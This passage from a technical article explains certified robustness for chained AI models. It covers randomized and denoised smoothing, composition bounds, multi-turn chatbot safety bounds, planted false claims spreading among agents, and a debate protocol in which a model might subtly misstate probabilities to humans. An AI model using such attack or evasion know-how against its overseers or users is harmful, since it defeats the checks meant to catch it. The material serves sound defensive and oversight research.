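The proof looks for the classifier that would lose the most votes when an attacker moves the input by $\delta$. This worst case has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, and even then the winning answer keeps a share of at least

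$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, moving the input by 0.25 leaves "cat" with at least 90% of the votes. At the certified radius, the guaranteed share falls to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no one can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

### The Lipschitz bound behind the vote

The radius is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz bound. Let $\hat p(x)$ be the exact share of the winning answer. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves that the score $\Phi^{-1}(\hat p(x))$ has a Lipschitz bound of $1/\sigma$. This score is zero when the share is one half, so its value at $x$ is a margin, and dividing by $1/\sigma$ gives the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat p(x))$.

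The share $\hat p$ has a finite Lipschitz constant even without the transformation. The same paper bounds it by about $0.80/\sigma$, using only the fact that the function being averaged has absolute value at most 1. Since that function is also never negative, the bound can be halved to $0.40/\sigma$. A share of 0.99 then certifies a radius of $1.23\sigma$, while the transformed score certifies $2.33\sigma$. The first radius is smaller because it uses a single constant for all shares, even though the share changes slowly when it is close to 1.

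The bound of $1/\sigma$ holds for every $f$, however steep. For example, the routed system from the previous section, which jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$, outputs 1 with probability $\Phi(x/\sigma)$ under noise, so its transformed score is $x/\sigma$. If the share of each output under noise is known exactly, the certified radius is $|x|$, which is the distance to the jump.

### Smoothing a whole pipeline

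Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers any function, including one that makes random choices, so $f$ can be an entire pipeline, whatever routers and thresholds it contains. If ten models in a row each have a gain of 3, their product bound is 59,049, and the radius it certifies is very small. Smoothing instead adds noise to the pipeline's input, runs all ten models on each noisy copy and counts the final answers.

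High gains can still amplify the noise until the final answers scatter, which lowers $p$ and shrinks the radius. But the radius depends on how the whole pipeline responds to noise, so ten separate worst cases that never occur together don't affect it.

The certificate applies to the majority answer over many noisy runs, so it doesn't cover a system that runs the pipeline once and acts on the result. The runs must also be independent, which rules out a pipeline that remembers earlier runs. The certificate covers only changes to the input that received the noise. If a later model retrieves a web page, the certificate doesn't cover an attacker's edits to that page.

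Brau and colleagues say the method's two main drawbacks are the computation it requires and that its guarantee is only probabilistic. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with a 50-layer network. A pipeline that takes one second per run would need about 28 hours for 100,000 runs. Without producing a certificate, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds to return an answer using 100 noisy copies, but it abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

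The number of runs also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies give the same answer, the confidence bound stays slightly below 1, so the certified radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$. With 10,000 copies the limit is about $3.2\sigma$. Adding more noise raises the limit with less computation than adding more runs, but it also hides details the models need.

An attacker can also exploit the sampling to make the system abstain, without breaking the certificate. Near the edge of the certified radius, the winning class's share may be barely above one half, so a system that uses a limited number of noisy copies will often abstain. The next stage of the pipeline has to be able to handle these abstentions.

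### A denoiser followed by a classifier

Most classifiers do badly on noisy images because their training data included none. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a separately trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier and smooths the two as a single model.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, built this pipeline entirely from published models. Their denoiser was a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. Such a model expects an image scaled by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ with noise of variance $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ depends on the step in its noise schedule. To match the noise that smoothing adds, they choose the step at which

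$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ this gives $\alpha = 0.8$. The pipeline adds the noise, multiplies the result by $\sqrt{0.8}$, removes the noise in a single pass and sends the cleaned image to the classifier. After repeating this for thousands of noisy copies, the certifier applies the usual formula to the votes. (The diffusion model uses pixel values from $-1$ to $1$, so they halve the radius to express it on the usual scale from 0 to 1.)

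Neither model needs a Lipschitz bound. The certificate is valid even with a poor denoiser, but the classifier's answers are then less consistent, which reduces $p$. The table shows how much the denoiser mattered on ImageNet.

| Radius | Classifier trained on noisy images | Custom denoiser | Diffusion denoiser | Clean accuracy with diffusion denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 33% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
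| 1 | 37% | 14% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 19% | not reported | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 12% | not reported | 13.1% | 60.0% |

The classifier alone had a clean accuracy of 88.6%, so even the lowest noise level lowers accuracy by several points. At radius 1, the diffusion pipeline's certified accuracy of 54.3% is more than twice LipNeXt's, but LipNeXt's certificates need only a single run and no sampling. At radius 3, the pipeline's certified accuracy is about 10 points below that of the best earlier smoothing method in Carlini and colleagues' comparison.

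Each ImageNet certificate used 10,000 noisy copies. Carlini and colleagues give a latency of 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32. One certificate takes about four hours if that figure is for each noisy copy, or about eight minutes if it is for a whole batch.

A diffusion model normally removes noise over hundreds of small steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that a single pass gave better accuracy. They suggest that repeated denoising fills in missing details, which settles what the image shows before the classifier sees it. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) addresses a related problem, where the denoiser produces a convincing picture of something other than the original subject. The classifier tends to be less confident about such images, so the method drops them and fine-tunes the classifier on the rest. The paper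 reports the best certified accuracy among denoised smoothing methods at every radius it tested.

### Chaining smoothed stages

Smoothing stages separately is easy when the first stage outputs a label. If that label can't change within the certified radius, neither can anything that depends only on it. But many stages output an image, a position or a long feature vector, and two noisy runs almost never produce exactly the same output, so there is no majority to count. *Beyond Classification* (2025) applies the noise-and-denoise pipeline to tasks other than classification, where this problem can arise.

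Center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein introduced in 2021, replaces the majority with the centre of a ball. It runs the stage on noisy copies of the input and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. To certify that the centre can't move far, suppose a ball of radius $R$ around it contains a share $p$ of the outputs. By the bound on vote shares, this ball still contains more than half of the outputs after a perturbation of size $r$ if

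$$\Phi^{-1}(p) > r/\sigma.$$

The smallest half-ball at the new input then has a radius of at most $R$. It must overlap the old ball, because if they were disjoint, the two would together hold more than 100% of the outputs. Their centres are therefore at most $2R$ apart.

With $\sigma = r = 0.5$, the ball must contain more than 84.1% of the outputs. If a radius of $R = 0.3$ is large enough, the stage's output moves by at most 0.6, and the next stage needs a certified radius of more than 0.6 at that output. In practice the centre is an estimate, which makes the bound somewhat larger. Unlike a gain, this bound doesn't shrink to zero with the perturbation, because even a tiny $r$ leaves a possible movement of twice the radius of the half-ball. A long chain would have to tolerate that movement at every stage.

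*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) uses a related argument for feature encoders, the models that turn an input into a vector for later models. It gives the encoder's output a robustness score between 0 and 1 and proves that $\Phi^{-1}$ of the smoothed score is $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz. The ball argument follows from the same bound if the score is 1 for outputs inside the ball and 0 for all others.

Some pipelines use the original input several times. For example, one model may find the important part of an image, and a second may then examine that part more closely. If both use the same noisy copy, they form a single function and the ordinary certificate applies. Giving the second model a copy with fresh noise provides more information about the input, but it also makes an attacker's change easier to detect, just as averaging two noisy measurements makes a small difference clearer.

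Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, which Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2024, accounts for this with a result from differential privacy, a theory of how much noisy outputs reveal about their inputs. If the steps use noise levels $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_T$, together they have the same guarantee as one step with noise level $\sigma$, where

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{\sigma_T^2}.$$

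Each step may choose what to examine based on earlier outputs, but it must receive the input only with its own noise added. Two steps, each with a noise level of 1, are equivalent to one step with a noise level of 0.71, and 50 such steps are equivalent to one with 0.14. For a given final vote share, the radius is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, whereas a product of gains can grow exponentially with that number.

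### Perception followed by reasoning

Some pipelines use several perception models to estimate the probabilities of simple facts, then combine these probabilities with logical rules. Smoothing can certify a range for each probability. If the smoothed probability is $p$, it stays between $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r/\sigma)$ under a perturbation of size $r$. The certifier then searches these ranges for the values that make the conclusion least probable.

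Suppose a system concludes that a sign is a stop sign if it is octagonal and red. The smoothed probabilities are 0.95 for octagonal and 0.90 for red, and the reasoning step multiplies them to get 0.855. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a perturbation of 0.25 can lower them to 0.874 and 0.783 at worst. The product is then 0.68, so the conclusion is certified if it requires a probability of at least 0.5. A perturbation of 0.5 could lower the product to 0.45, so the certificate fails.

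This calculation assumes that the same perturbation can do maximum damage to both models. Rules can also help. If the system changes its conclusion only when two models agree, an attacker has to fool both at once.

More complicated rules make the worst case hard to find. Yang, Zhao and colleagues studied these pipelines in 2022 using Markov logic networks, which attach weights to logical rules. They proved that certifying the reasoning step exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

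### How failure probabilities add

Each range or radius obtained by sampling may be wrong. If a pipeline's guarantee depends on 20 such certificates, each with at most a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most $20 \times 0.1\% = 2\%$. This union bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. Assuming independence would lower it only to about 1.98%.

Bringing the total failure probability back to 0.1% requires a failure probability of 0.005% for each certificate. With 100,000 runs that all agree, this lowers the largest certifiable radius only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.72\sigma$. Smoothing the entire pipeline avoids adding failure probabilities, since the guarantee then depends on one certificate.

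The 0.1% is the chance that unlucky random samples produce a false certificate, not the chance that an attack succeeds. If a certificate is false, an attacker may be able to change the answer every time. A system that issues 10,000 certificates will issue up to ten false ones on average.

### Adding differences between stages

In *GenOS*, Priami (2026) asks how much the final behaviour of an AI coding workflow can differ when someone replaces a prompt with an equivalent one, rather than measuring the size of an input change. At each interface, the user declares which outputs count as equivalent, such as programs that return the same results.

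Priami compares two probability distributions by their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. The defect of a stage is the largest such distance between its outputs over all pairs of equivalent inputs, with equivalent outputs grouped together. For a chain of $n$ stages, he proves that

$$\text{final distance} \le \text{initial distance} + \eta_1 + \cdots + \eta_n,$$

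where $\eta_i$ is the defect of stage $i$. Suppose two prompts lead to equivalent specifications, and the later stages have defects of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01. If the workflow accepts a program 60% of the time with one prompt, it accepts one between 52% and 68% of the time with the other.

The terms add because a stage that treats equivalent inputs alike has a gain of at most 1 in total variation distance. Differences from earlier stages therefore don't grow, and each imperfect stage adds its own defect.

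The proof supports a slightly better bound than the sum of the defects. If two runs are in equivalent states with probability at least $1-a$, and the next stage keeps them equivalent with probability at least $1-b$, they stay equivalent with probability at least $(1-a)(1-b)$. Over 50 stages with defects of 0.02, this product limits the difference to $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 0.64, while the sum is 1, which allows any difference.

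The defects are hard to measure. The theorem uses the largest difference over all equivalent inputs, but Priami's sampling method covers only the tested pairs. With 100 pairs, five output classes, a tolerance of 0.02 and a 1% failure probability, his formula requires about 381,000 runs per input. Even then, one untested paraphrase that always produces a different program would give the stage a defect of 1. Priami proposes inserting the measured values into the theorem to certify the workflow, but the certificate is valid only if the tests include the worst pair.

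Hidden state can also make the measurements unreliable. If a model's behaviour depends on earlier calls, two prompts may look equivalent in one order but not in another, so Priami requires the state description to include the relevant history.

His demonstration uses six sorting programs and probabilities that he specified himself. Three equivalent prompts each led to an accepted program 60% of the time. A fourth prompt, with a 5% chance of being read as a request to modify the original list, changed the distribution of verdicts by 0.5 percentage points, well within the bound. The demonstration checks the mathematics but gives no evidence that language models have small defects.

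### Multiplying safety across turns

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that a chatbot stays safe throughout a conversation. In each turn, an attacker may change a reference message by a few characters. Let $p$ be the lowest probability of a safe outcome over every safe state of the conversation and every allowed message. The chatbot then stays safe for $k$ turns with probability at least $p^k$. The turns don't have to be independent, because $p$ covers the worst possible history.

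With $p = 0.9$ and 20 turns, the bound is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. To improve it, Liu and colleagues group conversation states into modes, which they find by clustering numerical representations of dialogues. In their example, a turn within a mode is safe with probability 0.98 and a turn that changes mode with probability 0.7. If there are at most three changes, the bound is

$$0.98^{17} \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.24.$$

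The bound depends mostly on the limit of three mode changes, and nothing in the example stops an attacker from causing more. If every turn changed mode, the bound would be $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008. Grouping can also give a weaker bound than the plain product. With $p = 0.95$ and the same three changes, the plain product is 0.36, while the grouped bound is 0.24.

The example also contradicts the paper's own definitions, so the figures of 0.12 and 0.24 can't describe the same chatbot. Since $p$ is the minimum over all safe states and allowed messages, the probability that a change of mode is safe can't be lower than $p$. If $p$ is 0.9, the grouped bound should be at least $0.98^{17} \times 0.9^3$, or 0.52. If changes of mode are safe only 70% of the time, $p$ is at most 0.7 and the plain bound is at most 0.0008.

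A second refinement has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues define $\beta$ as a lower bound on the probability that a turn is safe and also preserves most of the distance to unsafe states. Any turn that meets both conditions is safe, so $\beta$ can never exceed $p$. The improvement they claim for $\beta^k$ over $p^k$ when $\beta > p$ therefore never occurs.

Liu and colleagues applied their full method to six language models. For GPT-4o, they report a bound of 0.55 over five turns and 0.32 over ten, compared with 0.44 and 0.20 for the plain product. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the bound falls from 0.36 over five turns to 0.02 over twenty.

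Liu and colleagues estimated safety within a mode from the share of safe replies to 100 randomly edited prompts, so these values aren't worst-case bounds. If one edit in a thousand breaks the model, 100 random edits will miss it about 90% of the time, but an attacker who finds that edit can use it in every conversation. The models stayed safe more often than the bounds required, but the tests used only random edits and scripted escalations with random edits added. Neither attack searched for the most damaging message.

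## What can be claimed about the robustness of a multi-model AI system

The gains of a pipeline's stages limit how long the pipeline can be before its guarantee becomes too small to use. Suppose the last stage makes a decision and provably tolerates an input change of up to 1, which is its margin. Suppose also that the decision has to survive any change of up to 0.01 to the original input. The stages before the last may then amplify a change by a factor of at most 100. If there are $k$ of them, each with gain $G > 1$, this means

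$$G^k \le 100, \quad \text{or} \quad k \le \frac{\ln 100}{\ln G}.$$

| Gain per stage | Stages allowed before the last | Total amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 81 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 |
| 1.1 | 48 | 97 |
| 1.01 | 462 | 99 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 |

A larger margin helps little when the gain per stage is high. Doubling the margin from 1 to 2 allows one more stage if each stage has a gain of 2, and seven more if each has a gain of 1.1.

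Decisions earlier in the chain can lower the limit. For each stage that has a margin, dividing that margin by the product of the gains before it gives a perturbation budget, and the chain's budget is the smallest of these. With six stages of gain 2, the last stage gives a budget of 1/64, or about 0.016. But if a router after the third stage has a margin of only 0.05, the chain's budget falls to 0.05/8, or about 0.006, which is below the required 0.01.

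Using different distances for a stage's input and output also shortens the chain. Suppose every stage outputs 100 numbers and has a gain of 1 from Euclidean distance on its input to $\ell_\infty$ distance on its output. Converting back to Euclidean distance can multiply the bound by 10 at each interface, which limits the chain to two stages.

### Small radii and good test results

The six-stage limit applies to what can be proved from the gains. If each stage's true constant is 1.1 but the best available bound is 2, a system with 48 stages may be robust even though the proof covers only six. Similarly, the bound of $10^{264}$ for a transformer doesn't show that the model is fragile, which would require an actual input change that breaks it.

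Networks with low Lipschitz bounds are often robust. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small CIFAR-10 networks with clean accuracy of about 45%, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. Under strong attacks, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy. The comparison doesn't show how much of the 500-fold difference between the bounds reflects a difference in the networks' true Lipschitz constants.

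Good test results can't replace a proof. If a system passes 10,000 independent random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.03% of inputs drawn in the same way, but an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. However, a single failure within the stated radius refutes a certificate, as happened with the unsound cascades.

### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certificates may give users a false sense of security. A certificate doesn't show that an answer is correct, so a picture that an attacker has already altered can also have one. Cullen and colleagues conclude that users can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate.

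That conclusion is too strong when the attacker's power has a known limit. Suppose the picture the classifier receives has a certified radius of 0.5, and an attacker could have changed it by at most 0.3. The original picture then lies within the certified radius, so the classifier gives it the same answer, and any attack had no effect on that answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer can't change under such a limit, but point out that it may still be wrong. Their objection matters most when the attacker's limit is unknown.

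Attackers also aren't limited to changes that are small in the distance metric used for certification. Rotating an image slightly can move it far outside the certified ball, even though a person sees the same scene.

Attackers can also use a sound certificate to rule out the region inside its radius, where no adversarial example exists, and so search faster outside it. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing the radii only to trusted users. The certificate still holds if an attacker learns its radius.

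Cullen and colleagues consider two replies, that a partial guarantee still improves security and that certificates are currently tools for specialists, who can explain them to wider audiences later. They answer that the word "guarantee" may lead organisations to neglect other protections, and that managers without technical training may misread it. They support this prediction with a comparison to privacy guarantees rather than evidence from organisations that use certificates. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the prediction, is to make certificates one part of a security process that also includes screening, monitoring and human review.

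### Text, sampling and tools

Systems built from language models raise a more basic problem, because there is no agreed distance between texts. Levenshtein distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. "The transfer is now approved" and "The transfer is not approved" are one edit apart, while a faithful paraphrase can be dozens of edits away. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026), a framework for testing systems of several networks, uses this distance for software that reads text in images. It counts two outputs as consistent if they are at most two edits apart, so it would accept the change from "now" to "not".

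*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) instead compares the sentences in two texts. The distance is the fraction of distinct sentences across the two texts that appear in only one of them. Changing one word in a one-sentence message gives the maximum distance of 1, the same as replacing the whole message. The measure ignores strings of ten characters or fewer and sets the distance to zero if this leaves both texts empty, so "Yes" and "No" count as identical.

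The paper uses this distance to estimate how strongly each role in a group of language models passes on changes. It divides the change in the role's output by the change in its input and averages the results over 200 questions with three alterations each. The estimates can help rank roles, but the paper warns that ranking roles is different from estimating the size of the effect. A perturbation budget requires the size of the effect, and it must use the largest ratio rather than the average.

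Language models also usually sample their outputs, so two runs on the same input can differ. One then has to compare probability distributions. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) does this with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Let $\Delta_k$ be the distance between two systems' outputs after stage $k$. The paper's argument gives

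$$\Delta_k \le \varepsilon_k + L_k\Delta_{k-1} + \xi_k,$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is the difference between the two systems' versions of the stage on the same input, $L_k$ is the stage's gain and $\xi_k$ is an allowance for stages that are only approximately stable.

Even with a gain of 1, this allowance limits the chain's length, because the allowances add up from stage to stage, as the defects in Priami's theorem do. The paper also assumes stability only for histories that a benchmark can reach, so the bound doesn't cover an attacker who creates a different kind of history.

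When a model controls tools, its errors have effects outside the system. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes control systems in which a language model sets the parameters of a conventional controller. If the controller has Lipschitz bound $L$ with respect to those parameters, a parameter error of size $\varepsilon$ changes its command by at most $L\varepsilon$. A loop that tolerates small command errors then stays near its intended behaviour, and how near depends on the size of the model's errors and the time between calls to the model.

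The guarantee is only as good as the limit on the model's errors. If $L = 2$ and the model's error exceeds 0.1 in at most 1% of calls, the command is off by at most 0.2 in at least 99% of calls. But if the system calls the model once a minute, the error may exceed 0.1 about 14 times a day. Actions such as deleting a file or sending a payment either happen or don't, so a Lipschitz bound can't limit their effects unless a certified check decides whether they go ahead.

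### How faults spread in tests

When they have no usable gains, researchers measure how faults spread. Chowdhury and D'Souza tested a rail-inspection system in which a detector finds objects near the track, and some of these objects trigger one of five classifiers, such as one that reads speed signs. They added simulated fog, snow, blur and noise to railway images and compared each network's output with its output on the clean image, so they needed no correct labels. They then scored each network by how often it deviated when the whole system failed.

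The images triggered only two of the five classifiers. The detector scored highest under all ten reported kinds of corruption. For fog, the scores were 0.45 for the detector, 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. By definition, the scores for each test should add up to 1, but the fog scores add up to 0.85 and the impulse noise scores to only about 0.10. The scores therefore can't be shares of the blame, although their ranking may still help engineers decide what to inspect first.

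A classifier may also fail because the detector sent it the wrong part of an image, and Chowdhury and D'Souza stress that their scores show correlation rather than cause. One of their rules is too lenient for a safety test. The detector passes if its detections on the altered image are a subset of the original ones, with matching labels and closely overlapping boxes. A detector that misses an obstacle because of fog can therefore pass, since its remaining detections are still a subset.

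Tests of a whole system can reveal amplification that tests of one part would miss. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. In one design, the last layer shrinks changes to less than a tenth of their size, yet the whole model amplified random noise by a factor of about 49. The model repeats a reasoning step with an estimated gain of about 1, and the amplification was about the same with 4, 8 or 12 repetitions. This fits the chain-length calculation, but the estimates come from random noise and don't bound the amplification an attacker could cause.

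Errors in language models' reasoning often disappear before the final answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into written reasoning and classified 21,238 continuations. The models ignored the error in 45.3% of the continuations, corrected it in 26.9% and carried it forward in 27.8%. These rates varied greatly by task. On grade-school arithmetic, the models bypassed 94.5% of the errors, probably because they could solve the problems without the written steps.

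Tests on short chains can hide how errors spread. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) points out that an error in the last step has no later step to affect. In four-step chains, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model made six of its seven errors at the final step and seemed immune to propagation. In six-step chains, it had a propagation loss of 0.19, with an uncertainty range of 0.06 to 0.35.

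### Faults in groups of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single language-model agents with four kinds of team, across 260 combinations of model, team type and benchmark with equal computing budgets. It reports that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator.

These numbers aren't ratios of failure rates. Kim and colleagues define them as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, which they estimate from execution logs. The failure rates differ much less:

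| Arrangement | Error amplification in logs | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator and direct exchange | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The last column follows from the average success rates. The amplification measure didn't significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other factors. It is also hard to interpret for independent agents, because the paper counts no coordination failures for them.

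Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in groups of agents and tracked how many agents came to rely on it. The claim reached every agent in groups with a central hub, about 98% in groups where agents communicated freely and about 92% in layered groups. Adding links within layers lowered the share in layered groups to about 82%.

They model the spread like an infection. In each round, an agent that relies on the claim passes it along each of its links with probability $\beta$, and an agent drops the claim with probability $\delta$. A small infection grows at first if

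$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta,$$

where $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius of the matrix of links, which measures how strongly the group feeds messages back to itself. For five agents that all read one another, it is 4. With the fitted values for freely communicating groups, 0.37 and 0.025, the left side is about 59 times the right.

The condition resembles the one for feedback loops and has a similar limitation. In a one-way chain, nothing returns to an earlier agent, so $\rho(A)$ is zero and the condition never holds, but a false claim can still travel to the end of the chain. Xie and colleagues also built a filter that traces where claims came from, which prevented the final spread in at least 89% of runs. Both their model and this result describe average behaviour, and an attacker could target the cases the filter misses.

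### Average error rates and worst cases

A simple formula often stands in for a guarantee about a chain of agents. If each of $d$ agents errs with probability $V$, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one agent errs is

$$1 - (1 - V)^d.$$

If ten agents each have an error rate of 5% and err independently, the probability that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this formula a coarse upper bound that depends on its assumptions. If the errors are not independent, the formula can give too low a figure. The union bound, which is 50% here, does not require independence, but it limits the chain's error rate only if the chain goes wrong only when some agent does.

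*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses the same reasoning to prove that $n$ independent agents fail at most $n$ times as often as one. It cites the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 as broadly consistent with its theory. But the 17.2 figure is compatible with the theorem only because it measures something other than the increase in failures. Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents, so a 17.2-fold increase in failures would contradict the theorem.

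Independence is also doubtful when agents read each other's messages. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of large models reached almost total consensus and corrected few errors, while smaller models stayed more independent. A model that makes fewer errors alone may therefore be a weaker check on other agents.

Even a correctly calculated average error rate can't replace a worst-case bound, because an attacker can search for the rare inputs that fail and reuse them. A perturbation budget covers every small change to one input, but it doesn't measure how often the system is wrong on ordinary inputs.

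### A Lipschitz assumption in debate

Lipschitz constants also appear in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), which proposes a way to supervise AI work that is too long for people to check. In its protocol, two models compete. Model A carries out a procedure step by step, and model B can challenge one step. People then judge only that step.

The paper's example is a review of research on caffeine and learning, in which one step is to decide whether a study has a clear flaw. People may disagree, so A states the probability that a person would say yes. If A states 3/4 and B challenges it, human raters answer the question, and A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4.

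A could misstate every probability by an amount too small to detect, and over thousands of steps these errors could change the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the procedure is $K$-Lipschitz with respect to the human answers, meaning that if the probability of every possible human answer changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of the final answer changes by at most $K\varepsilon$.

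The value of $K$ depends on how the procedure uses the answers. If it returns one of 100 answers at random, $K$ is 1. If it accepts only when all 100 answers are yes, $K$ can be as high as 100. In that case, lowering the probability of each yes from 100% to 99% lowers the chance of acceptance from 100% to about 37%.

A larger $K$ requires a more precise check, because the protocol tests a challenged step with a tolerance of about $1/(600K)$. The number of samples needed to estimate a probability is proportional to one over the square of the allowed error, so the number of human answers grows with $K^2$. For a fixed $K$, the number of answers doesn't grow with the number of steps, $T$.

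The protocol saves human effort only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. Every procedure with $T$ steps has a $K$ at most proportional to $T$, but this general bound only limits the number of human answers to a multiple of $T^2$, which is worse than asking about every step. The constants are also very large. As printed, they require about 20 million human answers for $K = 1$ and 2 billion for $K = 10$. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and the result is better read as a description of how the number of answers grows than as a guide to how many raters to hire.

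Newhouse and colleagues list this protocol as a possible use of Lipschitz certificates for networks. But the $K$ that the protocol needs describes how a whole procedure responds to changes in human judgement, and a bound on how a transformer responds to changes in its input wouldn't provide that. The assumption also doesn't protect against a judge who is completely wrong about even one question. The largest change in an answer's probability is then 1, and a bound of $K \times 1$ allows any result when $K$ is at least 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when judges give wrong answers to some of the questions.

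### What a defensible claim states

Consider a system that identifies road signs. An encoder turns a photograph into a list of numbers. A router reads this list and chooses a classifier, which receives the same list through an adapter. A language model then writes a report from the classifier's label. For one photograph, a defensible claim could contain the following:

| What to state | Example |
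|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Any change to the photograph with a Euclidean size below 0.05, for colour values from 0 to 1 |
| Distances | Euclidean at every interface, so no conversion factors |
| Gains | At most 2 for the encoder and 1.5 for the adapter, proven for all inputs |
| Margins | 0.1 for the router and 0.24 for the classifier, each measured on its own input |
| Routing | The router's choice stays fixed within the perturbation set |
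| Confidence | At most a 0.1% chance that the classifier's margin, which comes from sampling, is wrong |
| Uncertified parts | Whether the label is correct, how the language model words the report, and any documents it retrieves |

The router's limit on the change to the photograph is $0.1/2 = 0.05$, and the classifier's limit is $0.24/(2 \times 1.5) = 0.08$. The budget is the smaller of the two, 0.05. Leaving out the router would raise the stated budget to 0.08, which could make the claim false. If the steepest slope found in tests replaced the encoder's proven gain, the number would be the same but no longer proven.

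The claim covers one photograph because the margins depend on the input. A claim about typical performance also needs the system's certified robust accuracy at a radius of 0.05. If engineers later let the language model read the photograph as well as the label, the model's input can change even when the label doesn't, so the claim no longer covers the report.

### Stability and capability

Even a complete claim of this kind covers only whether similar inputs get similar answers. Someone could swap the names of all the labels, so that every stop sign is labeled a speed limit sign, without changing any gain, margin or certified radius. A certificate therefore doesn't show whether the answers are useful or dangerous.

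Combining models can also create abilities that neither has alone. One model may translate German into English but not do mathematics, while another solves mathematical problems only in English. Together they can solve problems written in German. The product of their gains limits how much a small change in the question can change the answer, but a second model that got every problem wrong could have the same gain. Evaluators therefore have to give the combination tasks and check its answers to find out what it can do.
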